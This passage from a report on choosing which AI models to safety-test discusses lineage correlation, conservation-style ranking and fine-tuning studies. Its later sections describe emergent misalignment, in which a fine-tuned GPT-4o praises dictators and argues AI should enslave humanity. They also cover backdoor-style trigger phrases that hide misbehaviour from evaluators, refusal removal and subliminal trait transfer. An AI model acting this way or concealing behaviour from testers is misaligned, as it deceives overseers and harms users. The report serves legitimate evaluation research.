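Twelve clean results also don't show that a fault is rare. If 22% of lineages had the fault, twelve randomly chosen lineages would all pass about once in twenty surveys, so an evaluator who wants 95% confidence can't rule out that a fifth of all lineages have it. If the twelve systems were all variants of one lineage, clean results would give almost no evidence about the other lineages.

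### Judging one system and comparing two

An average over many systems is little help with a release decision, because it removes the differences between systems that the decision depends on. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it answers at most 25% of harmful requests, and the average over all systems is 20%. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, 31% of systems are over the limit. Knowing that the model's own lineage averages 20% lowers that share to one in eight, because variants scatter around the lineage average by only 4.4 points. If fine-tuning adds enough variance to bring *r* down to 0.4, the share rises to one in three. More tests of related systems can make the averages more precise, but only a test of the model itself, or evidence about what its particular fine-tuning does, can reduce these fractions.

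In *The Granularity Gap*, for example, Keough (2026) scored eight of Google's Gemini models from three generations for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst. Without special instructions, the 2.0 generation averaged 1.90 and the 2.5 generation 2.64. Across all the study's conditions, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. An average for the family would have made the 2.5 models look better than they were and the best 3.0 model look worse.

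A brief instruction not to agree with false premises lowered the average score for all eight models from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than the one between the 2.0 and 2.5 generations. This is one reason to test a release in the configuration people will use. The exact scores may be unreliable because Keough worked alone and the main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and got the best score.

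Comparing two lineages requires testing several variants of each. With one variant from each lineage, the difference between the lineages' averages has a standard error of 6.2 points, because either variant may be atypical. Testing six from each reduces the error to 2.5 points, while testing other lineages doesn't reduce it. Telling two particular systems apart requires a longer test if they are variants of the same model. Scores of two variants typically differ by about 6 points and scores of two unrelated systems by about 14, so distinguishing the variants with the same confidence takes roughly five times as many questions.

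### A rule from conservation

None of these calculations accounts for how many people use a system or how much harm it could do. Conservationists who cannot save every species have a similar problem, because some species are unlike any other and some matter more to people. *The Noah's Ark Problem* (Weitzman, 1998) gives a formula for ranking conservation projects. In its model, the ark is too small for all the species, a place on board improves a species' chance of survival, and Noah wants to preserve as much diversity and direct value as he can.

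Courtois, Figuières and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation priorities when species interact*, state the rule as

*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* / *C*

Noah works out *R* for every species and takes them aboard from the highest value down until the ark is full. Each term in *R* has a counterpart in testing.

| Term | For a species | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, distinctiveness | How far it is from its nearest relatives | How far its behaviour is from that of systems already tested, for example by PhyloLM distance or CAPA |
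| *U*, direct value | Its usefulness or appeal to people | Number of users times severity of the possible harm |
| Δ*P*, gain in survival probability | How much protection improves its chances | How much the test improves the chance of finding a serious fault before it does harm |
| *C*, cost | Cost of protecting it | Cost of the test, plus the set-up if the lineage is new |

Suppose the evaluator has tested the official release of a popular model and is choosing what to test next, using made-up scores out of ten for distinctiveness (*D*) and direct value (*U*). A compressed copy with many users has a *D* of 1 and a *U* of 8. The earlier test already gives the evaluator a good idea of how the copy will behave, so Δ*P* is only 0.1. Testing it takes one evaluation, so *R* is 0.9. A little-used model from a new lineage has a *D* of 8, a *U* of 1 and a Δ*P* of 0.5, but testing it takes three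 evaluations, so *R* is 1.5. A version of the popular model fine-tuned to remove its refusals has a *D* of 4, a *U* of 6 and a Δ*P* of 0.5, and testing it takes one evaluation, so *R* is 5. The fine-tuned version therefore comes first, and the compressed copy comes last despite its many users.

The result depends on adding distinctiveness and direct value, which have no natural common unit. Metrick and Weitzman (1998), in *Conflicts and Choices in Biodiversity Preservation*, called the "fuzziness of the objective function" the core issue in the field. In practice, appeal can easily outweigh distinctiveness. Moore, Stokes and colleagues, in *Noah’s Ark in a Warming World*, found a large bias towards vertebrates in American spending on endangered species. Two fish, Chinook salmon and steelhead, received 32% of the recorded spending between 1993 and 2016. An evaluator who never decides how much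 distinctiveness is worth could likewise end up testing only famous products. Stating the purpose of the test first makes it easier to choose units, because *D* matters most in a search for unknown failures and *U* matters most when the aim is to protect current users.

Weitzman also proved that Noah's best policy is to protect some species as fully as possible and leave the others with the minimum. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) illustrates this with two species, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with 1%. The same sum of money would raise either chance by one percentage point, and Noah should spend it on the species that is almost safe. Genes that both species carry disappear only if both die out, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%. Making the first species certain to survive removes that risk, while raising the second one's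 chance to 2% lowers it only to 0.98%.

Taken literally, this would mean perfecting the test of a system the evaluator already knows well. That conclusion depends on the example's assumption that an extra percentage point takes the same effort at 99% as at 1%. Courtois and colleagues point out that the extreme policy may no longer be best when each further gain takes more effort than the last. This is usually true of testing, because the first thousand questions catch the common faults and the next thousand mostly catch the same ones. The ranking is still useful, but the evaluator should recalculate it after each test and move on when Δ*P* has fallen.

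Another difference is that in Weitzman's version, protecting one species of crane does nothing for another, whereas testing a base model also provides information about its variants. Courtois and colleagues extended the rule to species that affect each other's survival, such as predators and prey, and their version fits testing better. Suppose an evaluator who tests a base model learns 60% as much about a certain variant as about the base, but one who tests the variant learns only 20% as much about the base as about the variant. If both tests cost the same and are equally informative about their own subject, the base model should be tested first unless the variant's own value (*D* + *U*) is more than twice the base's. A base model that nobody uses directly can therefore be worth testing before a popular product built on it, as long as the aim is to learn about the whole lineage and not to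 clear that product for release.

### How linguists choose languages

Linguists who look for patterns common to all human languages also choose their samples by ancestry. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their grammar because both descend from Latin, so finding the same feature in both hardly counts as two separate pieces of evidence. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, calls this Galton's problem. Joseph Greenberg, who began the modern search for such patterns, used only 30 languages in 1963, but he drew them from different families and regions. That made them a better sample than a hundred languages from one family would have been.

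One of Jäger's examples shows how relatedness can create a false pattern. Worldwide, languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, but within a single large region the trend is weak and sometimes reverses. Much of the worldwide trend arises because many languages in Australia, Oceania and the Americas have both few speakers and few sounds. Similarly, an evaluator with results from 500 variants of two lineages has only two independent cases, and might find that larger models refuse more often only because one lineage happens to have both larger models and stricter refusals.

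Sampling by family still leaves some dependence between languages, because they also borrow from their neighbours. Distillation and shared training data also make separate model lineages alike, which is why twelve lineages trained on one data recipe count as so few independent systems. Linguists with large databases now often keep all their languages and include the family tree in the statistical model, as Jäger does with 422 languages. An evaluator who already has results for many variants can likewise keep them all and include their lineage in the model, but the extra results won't make up for lineages that nobody has tested.

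### When lineages, variants and stakes are unequal

The formulas for the effective number of systems and the best *m* treat lineages as exchangeable, meaning that before testing, the evaluator has no reason to treat one differently from another. But a few lineages account for most of the use. Suppose one lineage has 90% of all use and gives harmful answers to 10% of test prompts, while nine others share the remaining use and each give harmful answers to 50%. The average rate over lineages is 46%, but the average weighted by use is 14%.

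Weighting the results by use corrects the average, but it can also reverse the advice to test as many lineages as possible. When one lineage has 90% of the use, the evaluator is certain to include it, so its difference from other lineages no longer adds chance error. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences among its variants. If all tests cost the same, the best plan divides them between the dominant lineage and the rest in proportion to each group's share of use times its standard deviation. With the earlier standard deviations of 4.4 points within a lineage and 10 points among all systems, a budget of twelve tests would cover nine or ten variants of the dominant lineage and two or three other systems. The weighted average then has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.9 for one variant of the dominant lineage and eleven other systems. This assumes that use is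 spread evenly over the lineage's variants. If most people use a single variant, the evaluator should start with that one.

If there are many lineages of different sizes, the evaluator can instead draw lineages at random, with probability proportional to their use, and test the same number of variants from each. *Optimal two-stage sampling for mean estimation in multilevel populations* (2020) compares this design with two that give every group an equal chance of selection, for populations in which a group's size is related to its members' results. If the evaluator also chooses variants in proportion to use, a plain average of the scores estimates the rate that users encounter. Unequal sizes also affect *r*. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter (2015) report in *Effects of Cluster Sizes on Variance Components in Two-stage Sampling* that the relative sizes of the variance components change dramatically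 with how much group sizes vary. The 0.81 comes from a training experiment in which nearly every pretraining run had the same number of variants, so it may not hold for public models, where one lineage can have thousands of variants and another only a few.

The formulas also treat variants as random draws from their lineage, but people make variants for a purpose. Some are compressed copies, some are fine-tuned for medicine or law, and some have had their refusals removed. Even within a kind, the released variants may be atypical, because a developer can try many versions and release the one that scores best. It helps to stratify, which means sorting the variants by kind and sampling each kind separately. Suppose compressed copies account for 70% of a lineage's use and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, while fine-tuned versions account for the other 30% and have a standard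 deviation of 8 points. Of twelve tests, about three should then go to the compressed copies and nine to the fine-tuned versions, because the fine-tuned versions vary much more.

Finally, an average weights every percentage point equally, whichever system it comes from. Suppose 5% of variants have lost their safeguards and answer every harmful request, while the others answer 10%. The overall rate is 14.5%, and the unsafe variants can't be detected from that figure alone. A random sample of twelve variants would include none of them 54% of the time. An evaluator who cares about the worst cases should therefore choose the variant most likely to be dangerous, test it separately and report its result outside the average. Averaging over eleven unrelated systems instead of twelve raises the standard error only from 2.9 to 3.0 points.

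## Training experiments that separate shared ancestry from shared data

Two variants of one model share both a pretraining run and its data, so either could be the reason they fail the same test items. Separately built models usually differ in data, size, architecture and post-training all at once, so comparing them doesn't show which is responsible. To find out, researchers have to train models for the purpose, usually by repeating a pretraining run on the same data with a new random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training text.

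### Earlier experiments with seeds

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that models trained with different seeds can reach nearly the same accuracy but disagree on individual predictions and differ in measured bias. The paper calls this underspecification because the data and accuracy score do not determine which of many possible models training will produce.

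*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) pretrained ten models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. Results on single items were so noisy that comparing one large model with one small one was misleading. In these early models, changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement than changing the fine-tuning seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) repeated the pretraining of Google's BERT model and found that measured bias shifted with the pretraining seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended the approach to models that generate text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and concluded that training was largely stable, with some exceptions.

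None of these studies included a model with refusal training, so they couldn't show whether a safety result on one run holds for another.

### An experiment with 150 models

Chang and colleagues, whose preprint supplied the intraclass correlation of 0.81 in the budget calculations, designed their experiment to answer that question. They started from *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of text plus the choices made in filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, the collection includes three pretraining runs of a 1-billion-weight model that differ only in their seed.

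Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered a set of 3,212 disguised harmful requests 20 times each, and an automated judge labelled every response as a refusal or not. A model's item-level profile is its list of 3,212 non-refusal rates. Two profiles are highly correlated if the two models tend to refuse the same requests.

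Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. A request that gets past a model half the time can easily come out at 40% or 60%, so even one model tested twice would not match itself perfectly. The researchers corrected for this noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, meaning how closely each model's profile would match a second profile of the same model. To estimate a reliability, the researchers split the 20 responses in half and calculated the correlation *h* between the halves. Since each half has ten responses, they converted *h* to the value for twenty with 2*h*/(1 + *h*). An *h* of 0.90 gives a reliability of 0.947.

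For one data recipe, the observed correlations were 0.930 for variants of the same run and 0.767 for separate runs. Correcting for reliabilities of about 0.945 raises these to 0.984 and 0.81. Both rise by the same proportion, so the correction can't have created the difference between them.

### Which requests a model fails on

The corrected correlations across all 25 recipes were as follows.

| What the two models share | Pairs of models | Average correlation | Range across pairs |
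|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 |
| Data only | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 |

The correlation is 0.173 lower when two models come from different runs on the same data than when they come from the same run. Using different data as well lowers it by another 0.032, less than a fifth as much. In all 25 recipes, the average correlation is highest for models from the same run and lowest for models trained on different data. Sharing data without sharing a run therefore does little to make two models fail on the same requests.

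Much of the 0.779 correlation between models that share neither ancestry nor data arises because some requests are hard for every model to refuse and others are easy. For 1,212 of the requests, Chang and colleagues could estimate how two recurring features affected each model and subtract those effects. The correlation then stayed high, at 0.946, for variants of one run, but fell to 0.421 for separate runs on the same data and 0.365 for models with different data.

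The small effect of data may be partly due to the choice of recipes. Many of the 25 are filtered or mixed versions of the same sources, and the researchers sort them into just five groups. Models from one recipe, which kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest, had an average correlation of only 0.647 with models from other recipes. Developers who collect very different data might well see a bigger effect than the one measured here.

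### Repeating a run from the same seed

Two variants of one run also share its seed, so the researchers checked whether the seed alone makes them alike. They pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, so all three runs had the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other, slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds and far below the 0.985 for variants of a single run.

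Runs with the same seed end up with different weights because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a short trial, the weights of two such runs differed by a few parts in a million after one training step and by about 2% after a hundred. By the end of a full run, the distance between the weights of one repeat and the original was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference to the refusal profiles.

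A developer who repeats a pretraining run exactly, with the same code, data and seed, should therefore expect a model that fails on noticeably different requests from the original. An evaluator might miss this by relying on the test that Zhu and colleagues devised, which looks for shared starting weights. The test could well link the two models, even though they behave almost like separately built ones, because the repeated run's final weights still pointed slightly in the same direction as the original's (a cosine similarity of 0.11, against 0.0004 for runs with different seeds).

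Chang and colleagues also traced part of the difference between runs to a single internal quantity, a model's value along a direction in its internal activity that earlier research had associated with refusing. For each request, they replaced one model's value with that of a model from another run. This closed 49% of the gap between the correlation typical of separate runs and that typical of variants of one run. When they assigned the values to the wrong requests, the two models' profiles became less similar. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to lie in how strongly each request triggers refusal, at least in the one data recipe they tested.

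### How often a model fails

Data matters much more for a model's overall failure rate, accounting for 49% of the variance. This is consistent with the correlations because a correlation ignores a profile's overall level. Suppose three requests get past model A 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and past model B 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Their profiles have a correlation of 1, although B fails 20 percentage points more often. Model C, with rates of 50%, 30% and 10%, has the same average as A but a correlation of −1 with it. In the experiment, the choice of data mostly moved the whole profile up or down, while a new run changed which requests got past the model most often.

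The variance shares are less secure than the correlations, since they change with the judge and with the type of request.

| Measure | Data | Run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge, corrected for its errors | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Second automated judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Only responses on which the two judges agree | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Main judge, harmless requests | 12% | 72% | 16% |

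The first two shares total 72% to 84% in every row, so the case for testing few variants per lineage doesn't depend much on the judge. The value of separate runs on the same data is far less certain. By the second judge's figures, twelve such runs would count as 3.4 independent systems instead of 1.9. On harmless requests, where a refusal is the mistake, the run clearly matters more than the data.

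### Smaller models and human labels

Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on one data recipe with models of 150 million and 300 million weights. Variants of one run again had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, while separate runs had correlations of 0.784 at 150 million and 0.770 at 300 million, compared with 0.814 at 1 billion. They had predicted that this gap would shrink as models grew. It was smallest at 1 billion but did not clearly differ between the two smaller sizes. When they counted only harmful answers, the gap was smaller at 150 million than at 1 billion. These results don't show a trend that can safely be extended to commercial models.

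The automated judge mistakes many refusals for answers. In a sample of responses from the 150 models, it counted 55% as non-refusals, while human readers counted 30%. If the judge makes the same mistake on the nearly identical responses of two variants, it could make their profiles look more alike than they are.

To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had produced each one. In their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for variants of one run than for separate runs, with a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294. In the judge's labels for the same responses, it was 0.203 higher. Neither figure is corrected for noise. The human labels therefore show a gap, but its size is uncertain. The two researchers were not independent of the study, and one had registered its predictions, but each researcher's labels showed a gap when taken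 separately (0.144 and 0.124).

### When the safety training changes

Ordinary fine-tuned variants differ in their training examples, not just in the order of them, so the figure of 0.984 doesn't apply to them. In one check, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples, about 13% of the data in the first stage of post-training, with the same number from other public collections. The correlation between models from the same pretraining run with the old and new safety data was only 0.558, compared with 0.814 for separate runs with the same safety data. New safety data changed the refusal profile more than a new pretraining run did. It also lowered the overall refusal rate from 49% to 25%, by the judge's count.

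Ancestry still had some influence. The correlation was even lower, at 0.470, when the two models came from different runs and were trained on different safety data. When both models were trained on the new safety data, the pattern was similar to before, with correlations of 0.966 for variants of one run and 0.788 for models from separate runs.

The change also affected some requests far more than others. Models from the same run had a correlation of 0.821 on requests from one public test collection and only 0.390 on those from another. The original safety data included training examples from the second collection, which probably explains the difference. An evaluator who knows what a fine-tune added or removed may be able to guess which earlier results still hold.

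### What this means for each purpose

Even within one data recipe, adding training runs improves an estimate of the general failure rate more than adding variants of the same run. Testing one variant from each of two runs estimates the recipe's average failure rate with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Testing four variants from one run takes twice as many tests and gives a standard error of 2.9 points, although the intervals around the two standard errors overlap.

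A new training run is valuable in a search for unknown failures even if it reuses the same data. Of the requests that get past one model at least 90% of the time, 75% also do so with another variant from the same run, 61% with a separate run on the same data, and 59% with a model trained on different data. Some failures count as not carrying over between variants only because their rate drops below 90%. A request got past one variant at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time in only one of about 241,000 comparisons. For separate runs on the same data, this happened in about two of every thousand comparisons.

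For a release decision, results from another training run are a poor substitute for testing the model itself, even if both runs used the same data and post-training. A developer who retrains a model from scratch should therefore repeat the search for failures. Results from another variant of the same run are a much better guide if only the order of the examples has changed, but the safety-data check shows that this advantage can disappear quickly.

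Refusal profiles can also help an evaluator check which model is behind a product. Chang and colleagues took one variant of each of the 75 runs and looked for its closest match among the other variants. They found the right run every time with all the requests, and 98% of the time with just 50 chosen at random. They identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run only 48% of the time, even with all the requests. After the change of safety data, they identified the run only 14% of the time with 50 requests. All 12 models still matched their own run with the full set, but sometimes by a tiny margin. A short test like this could confirm that a model is probably unchanged, but a failed match wouldn't show that the provider has switched to a different pretraining run.

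Comparisons need several training runs on each side. An evaluator who ranks two data recipes by testing one model from each gets the order wrong 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe. Rankings of attacks are even less stable. The most successful of 91 attack types on one model was also the most successful on the other in 67% of pairs of variants from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs with the same data. A lead of 10 to 20 percentage points between two attack types reversed in 2% of comparisons between variants and 25% of those between runs. Identifying the most dangerous attack on one model may therefore reveal little about the next model that the same developer trains.

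### Larger models and capabilities

All 150 models in the experiment have the same architecture and the same method of post-training, and the findings concern only refusals. The computing time required explains much of this narrow scope. Pretraining one of the 1-billion-weight models took about 745 hours of processor time on current hardware, while post-training it took about 30 hours. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each of ten runs with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 hours on older processors.

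Other studies from 2026 have repeated pretraining at somewhat larger sizes and measured capabilities. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight model with three seeds, which averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of benchmarks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of 0.03 to 0.56 points across several set-ups with 1.34 billion and 3.33 billion weights. The base models behind the refusal experiment were similarly stable before post-training, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs on the same data in their average score on ten benchmarks. After post-training, the standard deviation between those runs in refusal failures was 2.7 points.

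Average capability scores therefore seem to carry over well from one run to another, so a survey of general ability may need fewer repeated runs than a survey of refusals. But narrower measurements can vary more. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine runs of a 160-million-weight model on a simple task with names. Accuracy temporarily fell below chance during training in every run, but it fell to 14.7% in one and only to 36.3% in another.

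Researchers also disagree about how consistent the effect of a training change is across runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* and *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) both examine a short phase of training on artificial languages before the main run. The first study found a gain of 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed in models with 3 billion weights. The second measured how efficiently models learned various natural languages and found that the same change sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another.

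Stable benchmark scores don't show that two runs miss the same questions, because different sets of wrong answers can produce the same average. Research groups that already have several runs of a 3-billion-parameter model could check whether the runs do with little extra work, by comparing their answers on each question.

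## How fine-tuned versions differ from the model they came from

The variants in Chang and colleagues' main experiment differed only in the order of their training examples, and they refused almost the same requests. People who adapt a public model usually change much more. They train it on new material, store its weights at lower precision or average its weights with another model's. An evaluator who has tested the parent model then has to decide which results still hold for the adapted version.

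### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data has nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two popular general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety questions. The researchers trained each model on each dataset with five random seeds and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 100 models. They gave each one 440 harmful requests and used an automated judge to count how many it fulfilled.

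The share of requests fulfilled rose substantially in every combination, though the amount depended partly on chance. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another, a gap of about 40 requests. Some of this gap probably comes from randomness in the answers, since a single model's score also varied across five tests. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so one test of a variant is less reliable than one test of its parent. An evaluator comparing the safety of two fine-tuning datasets needs several models trained on each.

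The researchers also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, producing 50 more models. These fulfilled far fewer harmful requests than the models trained on human-written answers, so most of the damage seems to come from the new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. The size of the damage is harder to judge because the paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions released without instruction tuning, which would have had fewer refusals to lose.

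In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of five post-trained models on 9,000 examples of four routine tasks and tested it on three sets of harmful requests before and after. The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The table shows one model from each of the three developers, with results averaged across the three sets of requests.

| Model | Before | After sorting news by topic | After rating film reviews | After judging whether one sentence implies another | After yes-or-no questions |
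|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.2% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 44.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 24.3% | 22.8% |

Across the four tasks, the rise averaged about 13 points for Qwen, 3.5 for Llama and 0.5 for GLM. The most damaging task was film reviews for Qwen and, by a small margin, sentence pairs for Llama. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a dataset that did little harm to one lineage will do little harm to another. The three small falls in the table may well be noise, given how much Fraser and colleagues' results varied by seed.

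Particular examples in a fine-tuning dataset can greatly affect the safety of the resulting model. In *DataShield*, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and tested them on a set of harmful requests. The models complied with between 24% and 62% of the requests, with Microsoft's Phi-3-medium at 62%. When the researchers deleted the training examples that their method ranked as riskiest before fine-tuning, Phi-3-medium complied with only 17%, compared with 59% when they deleted examples at random. Two variants whose model cards list almost the same training data could therefore differ widely in safety.

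### What public fine-tunes look like

Researchers made all of these variants, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested variants that other people had published on Hugging Face. They used 15 benchmarks grouped into four scores. The table shows how eight of the variants differ from the official instruction-tuned model, in rounded percentage points. A minus sign always means a worse result.

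| Variant and purpose | Resists harmful requests | Resists cyberattack requests | Accepts harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | |
| code-instruct (programming) | −3 | −2 | +13 | −12 |
| CyberXP_Agent (cybersecurity) | −2 | +16 | +10 | −10 |
| Abliterated (removing refusals) | −2 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14 | −30 | −1 | −12 |
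| **From Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (programming) | −13 | −16 | −9 | −17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (calling software functions) | +18 | +8 | −30 | −1 |
| DynaGuard (filtering content) | 0 | −4 | −23 | −14 |
| hh_harmful (trained on harmful data) | −3 | +3 | −19 | −6 |

A variant's stated purpose is a poor predictor of its results. The two programming models differ by ten points on harmful requests, and the model trained on harmful data lost only three points. An evaluator who reran only the harmful requests would see Qwen3-1.7B-FC as a safety improvement, but it also refuses many more harmless requests. Internal similarity to the parent model is not a reliable predictor either. Han and Takahashi compared the internal direction associated with refusing in each variant and its parent. The two directions were almost identical for Sushi-Coder, even though it had the largest overall loss of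 the Qwen variants.

The published average for Llama is a loss of 4.9 points on harmful requests, but it counts Meta's pretrained model as one of eight fine-tunes. Meta built the official model from the pretrained one, which never had the official model's refusals. Excluding the pretrained model reduces the average loss to 3.1 points and the loss on cyberattack requests from 4.8 to 0.6. Aegis-SFT-DPO has figures close to those of the pretrained model, which would make sense if the maker of Aegis-SFT-DPO started from that model, without Meta's post-training.

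Knowledge and reasoning scores fell in all eleven remaining variants, by an average of about nine points in each lineage. This casts doubt on the common assumption that capability survives fine-tuning. But the official Llama model scored only 16.9 out of 100, less than guessing would earn on a four-option test, so the score probably depends heavily on whether a model answers in the expected form. A model that has learned to output code may know as much as before and still fail such a test. Scores also fell in two larger lineages, by 13 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.5 for Qwen3.5-27B. An evaluator who relies on the parent's capability scores should at least check that the variant still answers in a form the grader can read.

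Small differences in the table mean little because Han and Takahashi used three automated judges, and all three gave the same label on only 22% of items. The researchers also chose well-documented variants and deliberately included unsafe ones, so the averages do not represent Hugging Face as a whole.

The scatter among fine-tuned variants affects how useful they are for estimating a general rate. The eleven variants' scores on harmful requests have a standard deviation of about 9 points around their lineage's average, twice the 4.4 points assumed in the earlier budget example for variants that differ only by seed. If the spread between lineages is the same as in that example, the intraclass correlation falls from 0.81 to about 0.5. Twelve variants of one lineage would then provide as much information as nearly two separate systems, rather than 1.2, so separate systems are still much better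 for estimating a general rate. Errors in judging responses inflate the scatter, so the true correlation could be higher.

### Safety training that lasted

Not every study finds that later training makes a model less safe. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. A careful agent asks for the dose instead of guessing. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

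Plaut trained four open models to prefer the safer of two recorded attempts, then trained them again to prefer the more helpful one. The share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (*S*both − *S*help) / (*S*safe − *S*help)

where *S*both is the safety score after both stages, and *S*safe and *S*help are the scores after safety training alone and helpfulness training alone. If helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.0, safety training alone 2.0 and both stages 1.84, persistence would be 84%. That was in fact the average over the four models, with individual results from 64% to about 100%. In the opposite order, the gain in helpfulness almost disappeared.

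Plaut's setting differs from that of the fine-tuning studies in several ways. Most of ToolEmu, the benchmark Plaut used, consists of legitimate requests, so safety there means acting carefully and seldom requires refusing. Asking for the missing dose is also fairly helpful, so training for helpfulness would do little to discourage it. But answering a harmful request looks much like answering any other, and a model trained on thousands of direct answers may learn to answer harmful requests too. Plaut's two stages also used the same tasks and training method, whereas a company that fine-tunes a public model brings its own data. Plaut does not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo anything.

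All four starting models had been through their developers' safety training and still scored badly as agents, as did the 15 other open models that Plaut tried. Even before any fine-tuning, a good refusal score for a starting model would have given an evaluator little reason to trust an agent built on it.

### Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with very little data. Fraser and colleagues cite one study in which cheap fine-tuning cut a model's refusal rate for unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1%, and another that removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Some developers now fine-tune their own models this way to test the worst case.

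Fine-tuning on harmful data can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. The answers never mentioned the holes, and the data contained nothing about ethics or AI. On eight selected open questions about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time. It praised violent dictators, recommended dangerous acts and argued that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o did none of this on the same questions.

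The researchers then varied the fine-tuning data to find the cause. Secure code had no such effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. The fine-tuned model still refused many harmful requests that a model trained to comply would answer, so a standard refusal test could miss most of the change. In another version, the disturbing answers appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. An evaluator who doesn't know the phrase could run many tests on such a variant and find nothing.

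The effect was weaker in the open models that Betley and colleagues tried. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports disturbing answers in up to 50% of cases for some models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) examines why a model doesn't learn only to write bad code. Researchers can make a model learn this narrow solution by penalising changes in its behaviour elsewhere, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient, so ordinary training tends to find it.

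This makes variants with unusual training data worth testing for unknown failures, even in a well-tested lineage. The hh_harmful variant suggests that not every model trained on bad material shows the effect, but Han and Takahashi's benchmarks did not include the kind of open question that exposed it in GPT-4o.

### Traits that pass between models with a common base

Reading a variant's training data can fail to reveal how its behaviour will change, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. In another experiment, the teacher had become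 broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A student trained on its numbers also began to give some disturbing answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The trait generally did not pass between models built on different bases. The researchers explain this with a theorem about a single small training step, and a simplified version shows the idea. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, θ, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount, Δ. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a step that reduces the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

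Δᵀ(*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖²

which is a square and so can't be negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer applies.

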